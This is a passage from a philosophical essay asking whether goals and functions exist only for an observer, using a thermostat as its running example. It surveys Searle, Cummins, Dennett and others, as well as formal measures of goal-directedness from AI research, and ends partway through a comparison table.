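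People can also reconsider the goals that their other goals serve. For example, someone may decide not to have children. In Boorse's theory, reproduction is still part of the overall goal we use to identify the functions of that person's organs, even though the person isn't trying to reproduce.

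## The case that goals and functions exist only for an observer

Suppose that fever helps people survive infections. Saying that a feverish body is therefore working as it should assumes that survival is what the body should achieve. In 1890 the psychologist William James doubted that nature sets any such standard. In a passage quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), he argues that an animal's organs are indifferent to whether it survives, and that survival becomes a standard only when some intelligence adopts it, either the animal's own or an observer's.

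Later writers have argued more generally that functions or goals exist only for an observer. Some of their arguments would show that these are attitude-dependent, while others would show at most that they are description-dependent.

### Searle on standards

Searle's argument in *The Construction of Social Reality* has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Apart from conscious beings, nature contains causes and effects but no standards of success.
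2. Saying that a thing has a function implies a standard by which it can succeed or fail.
3. Standards come only from beings that value something.
4. Therefore, things have functions only relative to beings that value something.

Searle's main example is the heart. A heart pumps blood, and this helps to keep the animal alive, whether or not anyone knows it. Once we add that pumping is the heart's function, we can also speak of heart disease and of better and worse hearts. We don't speak of better and worse stones until somebody uses a stone for something, such as holding down papers. Searle thinks the difference comes from the value we place on life. If we thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better.

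Searle accepts that biologists discover functions, but he holds that they can do so only because they already value survival. In nature itself they discover only causes. In his later article *Social Ontology* (2006), he lists photosynthesis among phenomena that exist independently of observers. So on his view chlorophyll's part in photosynthesis is a fact of nature, but it counts as chlorophyll's function only relative to observers who value survival.

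Wright and Millikan reject the third premise because they think a thing's history can supply the standard. One of Searle's three objections is that his heart would still have the function of pumping blood even if every theory about how hearts are reproduced turned out to be false, so the ordinary meaning of "function" can't include such a theory. Millikan isn't trying to define the ordinary meaning, and Searle doesn't object to her introducing a new technical term.

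He also points out that colds spread germs and wouldn't exist if they didn't, so Wright's definition seems to give colds the function of spreading germs. This objection works against Wright but not against Neander, whose definition covers only parts that an organism's own genotype produces, and a cold isn't such a part. If selection favoured viruses that make people sneeze, spreading the virus may be a function of something in the virus, which doesn't seem absurd.

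Searle's remaining objection is that history leaves out the standard. Earlier hearts pumped blood, and this is why there are hearts now, but these facts only add more causes. Bauer, who believes that there are standards in nature without minds, takes this worry seriously. Some lineages survive and others die out, but it isn't obvious that the survivors have met a requirement. Human standards affect what people do, whereas a supposed standard of survival seems to have no effect on which lineages die out.

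Searle also offers evidence from language. The function of oars is to row, and rowing consists in pressing on water against a fixed pivot, but it sounds wrong to say that the function of oars is to press on water against a fixed pivot. He thinks this sensitivity to wording suggests that functions depend on observers. But statements about laws of nature are sensitive to wording too. It is a law that copper conducts electricity, but even if copper is the metal of somebody's favourite kettle, it isn't a law that the metal of somebody's favourite kettle conducts electricity. This doesn't show that copper's conductivity depends on an observer.

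### Functions that nobody values

Parasites are a better test of Searle's third premise. Okasha describes an ant infected by a liver fluke, a worm that needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the top, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. A biologist who doesn't value the survival of flukes can still say that the function of this manipulation is to get the fluke into a sheep, and a farmer who wants to exterminate flukes can agree.

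So although the statement about the fluke uses a standard, nobody has to value what the standard requires. Searle's own examples support this, since we can all work out what the heart's function would be for people who valued thumping. He could reply that the biologist is only saying what the function would be if somebody valued flukes. But whether the ant's climb helps the fluke to reproduce doesn't depend on who is asking, and neither does a passenger's speed relative to the track. Understood this way, the argument makes the functions of natural things description-dependent, because we have to specify the standard, but not attitude-dependent.

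To reach the stronger conclusion, Searle has to show that no standard is better justified than any other unless someone cares about it. The selected-effects theory gives a reason to choose survival and reproduction over thumping as the standard, since hearts exist because they helped animals survive and reproduce. This is a real difference between pumping and thumping, but it doesn't explain why a stopped heart has failed rather than merely changed, so Searle's objection has some force against the theory's account of malfunction.

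### Screwdrivers and worn thermostats

The argument seems more secure for artifacts, but critics have found problems there too. Searle says an object is a screwdriver only if people use it, make it or think of it as one. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, replies that this is at most a necessary condition. People use coins to turn screws, and Searle agrees that coins aren't screwdrivers. Physical features can't explain the difference, since both objects can turn screws. Appealing to the designers' intentions would require a reason to give designers more authority than users.

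Kroes also argues that Searle comes close to making people's attitudes irrelevant. Searle says we have no doubt that an object is really a screwdriver because its physical features enable it to work as one. If those features were enough, calling it a screwdriver would add nothing to a physical description. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* accepts that people intentionally give an artifact its shape and intend what it brings about, but calls Searle's further claim, that being a screwdriver is observer-relative, "either false or trivial".

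For Kroes, attitudes matter again once we consider malfunction. A good screwdriver can wear down into a bad one and eventually stop being a screwdriver. A thermostat can deteriorate in the same way. At first it keeps the room within half a degree of 20 °C. Years later the temperature swings by 6 degrees, and finally the switch sticks for good. We can describe each stage with physics, but when the thermostat became a bad one depends on how steady people want the temperature to be. Kroes thus gives Searle's conclusion better support for artifacts than Searle does, while showing that Searle's theory is incomplete.

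So by Searle's argument, the thermostat's function of keeping people comfortable is attitude-dependent. He would probably say the same of its goal, since he counts purposes among the things that observers add. But when we say that the system's goal is 20 °C, we may mean only that it acts to remove any difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C. That is a fact about causes, and it doesn't imply that 19.4 °C is bad. If a goal does require a standard, the dial setting is a better candidate than survival was, because the setting affects what the system does. Bauer similarly treats a supposed norm as a mere imitation if nothing makes targeted corrections.

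### Cummins on explaining a capacity

Searle assumes that a function always involves a standard of success, which the causal-role theory of functions does not require. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) begins by rejecting the idea that scientists mention a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. He imagines a sundial that nobody built. When an ancient building collapsed, a large piece of stone fell onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck there, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Indicating the time is now the stone's function, but it doesn't explain how the stone got there.

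Cummins thinks that functions explain what a larger system can do. On an assembly line, each worker performs a simple task, and the tasks together explain how the line can make a complicated product. In his definition, an item $x$ has the function $\phi$ in a system $s$, relative to an account $A$ of the system's capacity $\psi$, if two conditions hold:

1. $x$ is capable of $\phi$ in $s$.
2. $A$ appropriately and adequately explains the system's capacity $\psi$, partly by appealing to the capacity of $x$ for $\phi$.

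In the heated room, $x$ could be the bimetallic strip, $\phi$ working the switch and $\psi$ holding the temperature at 20 °C.

One can easily build an argument for observer-dependence from this definition, though Cummins doesn't. A part has a function only relative to an account of some capacity. Every system has many capacities, and nothing in nature determines which of them to explain, so an analyst has to choose. Therefore, the part's function depends on the analyst.

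The last step doesn't distinguish between depending on the analyst's attitudes and depending on the description the analyst chooses. A function is relative to a capacity, much as a velocity is relative to a frame of reference. The analyst chooses the capacity, but that choice doesn't determine which parts help to produce it. If the strip operates the switch, it contributes to holding the temperature even if the analyst believes that the clicking alone does so.

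Cummins writes of explanations being available, and an explanation can be available before anyone finds it. The correct account of the circulation, for example, was correct before Harvey worked it out. So $A$ doesn't have to be an explanation that someone has actually produced, although one could object that an account, unlike a frame, needs somebody to give it. If it did, pumping blood wouldn't have been a function of the heart before anyone had analysed the circulation.

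The word "appropriately" might also bring in the analyst's interests. Cummins discusses an account of the noise a mammal's circulatory system makes, in which each part adds its own sound and the heartbeat makes the whole noise throb. The account is true, but he doesn't want it to show that throbbing is a function of the heart. He says that an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all three criteria, since the noise is just the parts' noises put together. These criteria depend on the system and not on anyone's interests, but they come in degrees, and Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between functions and other contributions.

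The measures also allow functions that nobody wants. Suppose 1,000 houses each have a 4-kilowatt electric heater and behave like the example room. At 5 °C outdoors, the heaters run a third of the time and together draw about 1,330 kilowatts on average. At −5 °C, they draw about 2,220. If the town's power line can carry 3,000 kilowatts, the thermostats will overload it once the temperature falls below about −14 °C. Relative to an explanation of how the town can overload its power line, each thermostat has the function of making its heater run longer in the cold.

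Cummins could say that adding up a thousand heaters is too simple an organisation to make talk of functions worthwhile, but that wouldn't exclude a tumour that causes the body to grow new blood vessels to feed it, because explaining how a tumour grows can be as complex as any explanation in physiology. It seems better to accept that functions in Cummins's sense imply no approval and no standard of success. His theory then avoids Searle's argument, because the second premise isn't true of it.

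### A stuck switch and a wiring diagram

Malfunction is difficult to explain without a standard of success. Cummins's first condition requires a part to be capable of doing what it has the function of doing. A stuck switch can't turn the heater on and off, so under this condition it doesn't have that function and can't be failing to perform it. In a footnote, Cummins allows that we can sometimes properly say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't do so. But this refers to the designer's intentions, which he sets aside because brains and organisms have no designers.

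Godfrey-Smith's answer was to compare the part with others of its kind. Another comes from Cummins's comparison of functional analyses with wiring diagrams. Each symbol in a diagram stands for any object with a certain capacity, so we could say that a part malfunctions when it occupies a symbol's position but lacks that capacity. The stuck switch would then malfunction relative to the diagram of the heating system.

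This works only if the diagram takes precedence over the device. An electrician who finds that a heating system doesn't match its wiring diagram repairs the system, but an anatomist who finds that an animal doesn't match a textbook diagram may need to correct the diagram. Cummins's definition doesn't determine which to change. For the heating system, the owners' wish for a working heater decides the matter, so whether it is malfunctioning depends on their attitudes. For the animal, we would need some other standard, such as what is typical of its kind or what its ancestors' organs did.

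Cummins's theory makes the thermostat's functions description-dependent but not attitude-dependent. The theory doesn't affect the goal, because the heating system can hold the room at 20 °C whether or not an analyst chooses to explain how. Choosing a capacity to explain also doesn't make it a goal. An analyst can explain how the town overloads its power line, but the town has no tendency to restore the overload after an engineer strengthens the line.

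### Maturana and Varela on how a system operates

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that purpose belongs to an observer's account of a system in its surroundings, and does no work in explaining how the system operates. We can set out an argument for this view in four steps:

1. What a system does at any moment depends on the present states of its parts and on what is acting on them.
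2. A complete explanation of how the system operates therefore has to mention only these things.
3. A purpose connects what the system does to an outcome, and only someone who considers both can make the connection.
4. Therefore, the purpose belongs to that person's account and not to the system's operation.

The thermostat seems to fit this argument well. Its switch closes because the strip has bent far enough. Someone watching both the switch and the room can add that closing the switch keeps the room warm, but the strip would bend the same way if the thermostat were lying in a warehouse.

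If the argument works, it applies to both goals and functions, since both connect a system to an outcome. But the fact that an explanation can leave purposes out doesn't show that they exist only for an observer. An explanation that traced every molecule of air in the room wouldn't have to mention the air's temperature either, and the air would have a temperature even if nobody were there. Similarly, an explanation can leave out the room's tendency to return to 20 °C without being false, but it misses a real regularity.

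The third step shows that the boundary has to include the heater and the room, so the goal depends on how the system is described. Some boundaries are still better than others, because warmth from the heater returns to the sensor.

The second step is less convincing for a system with a dial. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the constructivist philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld, who draws on Maturana's work, points out that the goal of a feedback device is its reference value, which is already present inside the mechanism. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 changes how the thermostat operates, so an explanation of its operation has to mention the setting.

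Maturana and Varela could reply that the explanation needs only the position of the dial, and that an observer adds the idea that the setting refers to the room's temperature. They would be partly right, since the thermostat works the same way when a lamp warms its sensor in a cold room. Their argument therefore has some force against describing the goal as "a room at 20 °C", and more force against saying that the thermostat's function is to provide comfort. It has little force against the claim that the system corrects its sensor's temperature towards a reference value.

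### What works, and for whom

Maturana himself found it hard to describe living systems without something like a purpose. Von Glasersfeld quotes him as writing in 1970 that a living system's organisation "repeats only that which works", and objects that we can't say what works without some notion of value.

In evolution, "works" means only that some organisms survive and others don't. Von Glasersfeld thinks that nothing in evolution learns from the past, and that observers who say otherwise are speaking metaphorically. He says the same about the regulation of blood sugar, which arose from chance mutations that were useful. But a toddler who has burned a finger on a stove will avoid the stove next time. Something in the toddler must count the burn as bad, even if unconsciously, so the value belongs to the toddler and doesn't depend on an observer.

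In von Glasersfeld's account, a goal affects behaviour through something that exists now. A person who jogs to improve their health has learned, or at least believes, that jogging improves health. They recall this connection and act on it. Von Glasersfeld calls the recollection a "re-presentation", with a hyphen, because it replays earlier experience. A prisoner who plans to escape similarly has some idea of life outside, and chooses actions that have achieved the necessary steps before.

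If goals are re-presentations, as in von Glasersfeld's account, they depend on the person who holds them and has the experiences, not on an onlooker. Searle's test makes an exception for people's own attitudes, so von Glasersfeld's account doesn't show that goals exist only for an observer.

His constructivism gives goals no special tie to observers. He holds that knowledge applies only to the world as we experience it, and he argues that even the idea of change requires someone to compare at least two experiences and judge that the same thing has become different. This reasoning applies just as much to a planet's movement as to a goal.

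Von Glasersfeld says that the user always sets a machine's reference state. He borrows the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between a purpose "for" a machine and a purpose "in" it. If someone designs a lighter to light cigarettes, that is the purpose for the lighter, and once they have built it, the purpose is also in it. The purpose of showing north is in a compass because somebody designed it to do that, however its needle works. Pask's purpose "in" a machine is therefore closer to a function than to a goal.

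The distinction works well for the thermostat's function, but von Glasersfeld's claim about the reference state is too strong, because a cat brushing against the dial can also set it. We could refuse to call the new setting a goal because no user chose it, but we would still need another word for what the system is doing.

### Okasha on projection

Okasha asks whether goals are real but, unlike Searle, doesn't question biological functions. He suggests that people may project goals onto nature, a possibility that the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour already seemed to allow. If they do, scientists could stop talking about goals, or continue because such talk is useful even though it isn't literally true. He gives three reasons to take this possibility seriously, and presents his conclusions as provisional.

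One of Okasha's reasons is that "goal-directed" isn't a technical term in biology. The term is common in neuroscience and psychology, but biologists in general use "function" far more. Okasha grants that this proves little, and it is the weakest of his reasons. A physiologist who writes about a set point for body temperature may be describing a goal without using the word. The contrast with functions doesn't help much either, since Searle thinks functions depend on observers even though biologists mention them constantly.

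Okasha's second reason is more serious. Philosophers have counted as goal-directed a tadpole's development, a salamander's regrowth of a limb, a salmon's journey home and the writing of an article. Each reliably reaches its endpoint, but by a different mechanism. Okasha says we learn nothing about how the others work from understanding one. They may therefore not be a natural kind, a group whose members share some underlying nature that science can investigate.

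But things can share a property without sharing a mechanism. Carbon monoxide keeps the blood from carrying enough oxygen, while cyanide stops cells from using the oxygen they receive. Both are poisons, and this is a fact about what they do to the body, not about how we react to them. Knowing that a substance is poisonous also helps us predict what will happen if someone swallows or inhales it. Similarly, knowing that a system keeps a variable steady helps us predict what will happen when we disturb that variable.

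Understanding one control system can also help us understand another. Early cyberneticians, for example, compared a machine that overshoots with a patient's unsteady hand. The equations for how closely a controller holds its variable to a target apply to both heaters and cruise controls. So control systems have more in common than Okasha's list suggests. But we can't say the same of everything on the list, because nobody has shown that these equations explain how a tadpole becomes a frog.

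Okasha adds that definitions in terms of plasticity and persistence fit human behaviour badly, because people often pursue a goal only briefly or give up after one failure. He thinks we call their behaviour goal-directed because they have the goal in mind, not because they behave like a thermostat. One could reply that someone who gives up no longer has the goal, just as a heating system no longer holds 20 °C after someone turns the dial down. But this reply isn't fully satisfying, because we might say that someone has a goal even if they would give up at the first obstacle. "Goal" may therefore cover two or more real properties, which would explain why philosophers have found it so hard to define.

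The remaining reason comes from psychology, where many studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see intentions and purposes where there are none. If philosophers share this tendency, they may have grouped these processes together only because all of them look as if someone were aiming at a result. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but people who are too quick to see purposes could still be right in some cases.

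Experiments can help to separate those cases. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to scan the ground and plan a route. Okasha reports that experiments have shown they follow a simple rule, turning according to whether they can see horizontal lines. Observers were therefore wrong to think that the spiders were planning, but the spiders do reach their prey by different routes, which is evidence that reaching it is a goal in the sense of the system-property theory.

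Even if Okasha is right about projection, perhaps only the grouping depends on us. The stars of Orion form a constellation only because of how they look from Earth. Some are much farther away than others, and each would still be where it is if nobody had ever seen it. Similarly, we might group thermostats with tadpoles and salmon only because they all remind us of people trying to do something. The label "goal-directed" would then depend on our attitudes, at least as a name for the whole group.

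Okasha's argument doesn't apply to the thermostat's function. It applies to the thermostat's goal only if having a goal means belonging to that group. If having a goal means compensating for disturbances, opening a window is enough to show that the thermostat's heating system has one, however we are inclined to see the system.

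## Testing whether a system has a goal

Someone has to suggest that a heating system has the goal of 20 °C before anyone can test whether it does. In this sense an observer attributes the goal, but the attribution can be wrong, as it would be if the room stayed cold after someone opened a window. The computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett held a middle position of this kind about beliefs as well as goals, and both used the thermostat as their simplest case. Other researchers have since developed mathematical tests, some of which start from Dennett's ideas.

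### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we can legitimately say a machine believes or wants something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered such a statement useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought these statements were most straightforward for thermostats, whose structure we know, and most useful for systems whose structure we know very little about.

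McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple on-off thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He didn't claim that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", a phrase we use to describe one of its states.

He also gave criteria for judging such ascriptions. The beliefs should be consistent and should change sensibly as new information arrives. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should ascribe only as many beliefs as we need to account for its behaviour, so we should ascribe none to a stone. The thermostat's belief that the room is too cold meets these criteria because it comes from a reading and leads the thermostat to call for heat. A belief about the weather would fail them because nothing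 the thermostat does depends on such a belief.

McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat without talking about its beliefs or goals, but he found such language helpful when the upstairs of his own house became too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The actual fault was a stuck valve, which stopped a controller from turning off the hot water when it "tried" to. Each of these faults would have needed a different repair.

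*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. Explaining behaviour by wants is justified if it unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanistic explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of stimulus, and one chemical process is unlikely to explain all of them and nothing else. A single thermostat seems to fail this condition, because the bending of the strip explains every closing of the switch. But McCarthy pointed out that different thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, while the beliefs we ascribe to them stay much the same. So thermostats as a class may meet the condition even if no single one does.

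McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that a solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. He therefore doubted that two radically different ascriptions would fit a system of practical interest equally well. But a thermostat's behaviour is like a very short message, so the beliefs "the room is too cold" and "the sensor is too cold" both fit it.

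### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argued that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all there is to having them.

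The strategy can correctly predict the behaviour of even a lectern, but Dennett argued that in this case it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We can say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

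A more serious objection is that whether a predictor finds it useful to attribute a goal to a system is a fact about the predictor. Someone who knows nothing about wiring may find it useful to think that a thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, while an engineer can do without the idea. It would be strange if the thermostat had a goal for one of them but not for the other. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about people. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict our behaviour particle by particle, and to whom we would seem to have no beliefs.

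Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But if they didn't see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is, in his words, "perfectly objective".

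This reply works well for the thermostat's goal, because the room's tendency to return to 20 °C is a pattern of this kind and exists however clever the engineer is. It works less well for beliefs and desires, because someone could accept that the pattern exists and call it feedback instead. Dennett also allowed that two interpretations may predict a system equally well. He thought there would then be no fact about which is right, although it would still be a fact that they were equally good.

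### Which room, which boiler

Dennett thought that a simple thermostat can't even believe "the room is too cold", since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to them instead. He suggested that it believes at most that "the A is too F", where the letters stand for whatever we have connected it to. Its state concerns a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

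He then imagined improving the device by giving it an eye that could recognise shivering people, an ear so that people could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to work out that it was probably somewhere cold if it was in Winnipeg in December. It would also choose its own fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without changes to its internal organisation. Eventually its states would fit almost nothing except the temperature of this room, and Dennett was then willing to say that it had beliefs about heat and about the room. He saw no particular point at which this would begin to be true.

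The improvements should also change how the device responds to a lamp beside its sensor. A simple thermostat leaves the heater off, so its behaviour doesn't support "the room is too cold" over "the sensor is too cold". A device that could also detect shivering and complaints could register that these conflict with the sensor reading and turn on the heater anyway. That would be evidence that it was regulating something other than the temperature at one sensor. So we can check consequences of Dennett's account of what the belief is about by applying disturbances, as in Powers's test.

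### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's contrast between stances into a calculation. It compares describing a system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal. The paper puts the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two, because the device description, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

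An observer starts with a list of possible device rules and a list of possible goals, and gives each a weight. From these, the observer calculates how probable the system's recorded outputs would be if it were a device, $M_d$, and if it were an agent, $M_g$. If both were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation strongly favoured an agent. It still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device. But the only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the calculation couldn't have identified avoiding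 walls as the wall-follower's goal.

For the thermostat, suppose we record ten readings, five below 19.5 °C and five above 20.5 °C, and the switch is in the right position each time. The only goal on our list is a room near 20 °C. An agent with that goal makes the wrong choice with some unknown probability $\epsilon$, and Orseau and colleagues treat all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. A device has a separate unknown probability of the correct response for each kind of reading. Averaging over these possibilities gives

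$$M_g = \int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{10}\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{11}, \qquad M_d = \left(\int_0^1 p^5\,dp\right)^2 = \frac{1}{36}$$

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 77%. The agent description is more probable because it has only one unknown probability, while the device description has two. With fifty correct responses to each kind of reading, the probability that it is an agent rises to 96%.

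The table shows how the result for ten readings changes with the observer's lists. Each goal has equal weight, and so does each rule in the last row.

| Possible goals | Possible devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Room near 20 °C | Separate probability for each kind of reading | 77% |
| Room near 20 °C; heater always on; heater always off | The same | 52% |
| Those three, and a room far from 20 °C | The same | 62% |
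| The same four | Four fixed rules with one shared error rate | 50% |

Adding "a room far from 20 °C" to the list of goals raises the probability because an agent that had this goal but always made the wrong choice would behave exactly like our thermostat. We could avoid this by giving more weight to low error rates. The problem in the last row is more serious because each of the four goals predicts the same behaviour as one of the four rules, so the result would stay at 50% however long we watched.

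Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective. But a probability usually measures uncertainty about some fact, and they hold that we can describe every physical system either way, so it is unclear what fact the 77% is about. It seems better to treat the figure as a comparison of two sets of predictions. Anyone who uses the same lists and weights will get the same figure.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

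MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also begin from Dennett's idea, but they measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal by a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a numerical value. For every level of success that is possible, they find the most random way of choosing that achieves exactly that level, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice $D$ among $n$ options, based on the information $I$, the score is

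$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_q\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(D \mid I) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $q$ ranges over these most random ways of choosing and the average is over what the system actually does. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

The paper's example is a mouse that can move towards or away from a piece of cheese, and the same numbers apply to a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. Suppose half the readings are cold and half are warm. A thermostat that switches the heater correctly 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of keeping a room near 20 °C. One that is always correct scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A heater jammed on is in the correct state half the time and scores 0.

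But the jammed heater's score depends on the weather. The score rises to 0.37 if nine readings in ten are cold, and to 0.69 if all are cold. On a night cold enough to keep a working heater on constantly, the working and jammed heaters get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the score reflects only the circumstances a system encounters, and suggest that changing those circumstances might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

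A thermostat wired backwards also scores 0.69 for the same goal, because the measure tests for a connection between a system's behaviour and an outcome, and consistently avoiding the outcome counts as much as consistently achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such systems a negative score instead.

The choice of variables matters even more. If we allow goals about a system's own actions, any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score. The jammed heater would get it for the goal of staying on, just as Dennett's lectern could be described as wanting to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as the room's temperature. If we leave out the variable that the system is directed at, its score may be misleadingly low, so they warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

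The score also depends on how broadly we describe the goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell because more ways of moving would succeed, so success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the target. The score stayed higher when the algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

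*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition and also finds problems with looking for goals in a system's internal states. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The jammed heater gives that conclusion some support, since its score changes with the weather. But once we have fixed the variables and the mix of readings, a thermostat that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation.

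### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that observing what a system does is not enough to tell whether it has a goal. Its example is a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly. The rock blocks the pipe as well as a valve could, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

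They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The squares are icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. Suppose we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that learns about either change will start going left.

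The test can also identify what the mouse values for its own sake. If we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so by this test it isn't an agent. In our example room, with 5 °C outdoors and cooling as strong as the original heating, the temperature would fall towards −40 °C while the switch stayed closed.

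This is consistent with how well the thermostat copes with other changes, because it does so without changing its policy. If the heater weakens from 4.5 to 3 degrees an hour, it runs for half the time instead of a third. Only the readings have changed, and the policy is still to close the switch below 19.5 °C and open it above 20.5 °C. Plasticity and persistence require a system to compensate for disturbances, whereas Kenton and colleagues require it to revise the way it compensates. This requirement is much stronger, and if it were a condition for having any goal, simple control systems would have none.

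A slightly more complex thermostat could pass the test by monitoring whether closing the switch warms or cools its sensor, and reversing its rule when the effect reverses. We could then disconnect the sensor's reading from the room's temperature. If the thermostat stopped adapting to changes in how the heater affects the room, we would conclude that its goal concerned the reading rather than the room.

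*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition, which it calls "functional agency", and cites the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow when comparing such agency with the human kind. However, a thermostat fails the 2025 test and passes the 1943 one, under which negative feedback is enough for purposeful behaviour.

Kenton and colleagues show that their method finds exactly the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The agents must choose the best policy after every change, and the experimenter must be able to make the changes in ways that the agents can learn about. Someone must also decide beforehand which variables to include, and whether each describes an event or a rule connecting events. MacDermott and colleagues add that this test gives only a yes or no answer, while their own measures degree.

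### Reading beliefs into a machine

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently treat a machine's states as beliefs. They define a machine as a set of internal states, a set of inputs and a rule for how each input changes the state. To interpret it, we assign each state $y$ a belief $\psi_y$, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the outside world. We also need a model $\phi$, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis.

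The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change as Bayes' theorem requires. In the simplest case, if the input $s$ moves the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$, then for every hypothesis $h$

$$\psi_{y'}(h) = \frac{\psi_y(h)\,\phi(s \mid h)}{\sum_k \psi_y(k)\,\phi(s \mid k)}$$

where the sum is over all the hypotheses $k$. Whether an interpretation meets this condition is a fact about the machine's internal workings, and we can check it.

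But one machine may have several consistent interpretations. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that stores only the difference between two counts, such as the numbers of heads and tails observed. We can interpret it as deciding between two hypotheses about a coin, with equal starting probabilities. Suppose it has recorded two more heads than tails. If the hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, the machine's state represents a 69% belief in the first, but if they are 80% and 20%, the same state represents a 94% belief. Both interpretations follow Bayes' theorem at every step.

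We can interpret a simple thermostat as remembering whether the room was last too cold or too warm. If we connected the same mechanism to a water tank, we could equally well interpret it as remembering whether the water was last too low or too high. Consistency depends only on what happens inside the machine, so the beliefs we attribute to it can be consistent but false. When a lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat's belief is false if we take it to be about the room, but true if we take it to be about the sensor.

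These interpretations involve beliefs but no goals, although Virgo and colleagues suggest that a similar approach could include both. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which cites their work, gives a Bayesian reading of the control theory principle in its title. Roughly, the principle is that a controller that fully cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a model of what produces it.

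### Comfort as a candidate goal

All four tests can give definite results, but each requires the observer to supply something first.

| Test | What the observer supplies | Result for a simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | System boundary, possible goals and devices, and their weights | Anywhere from 50% to 96% agent in the examples above |
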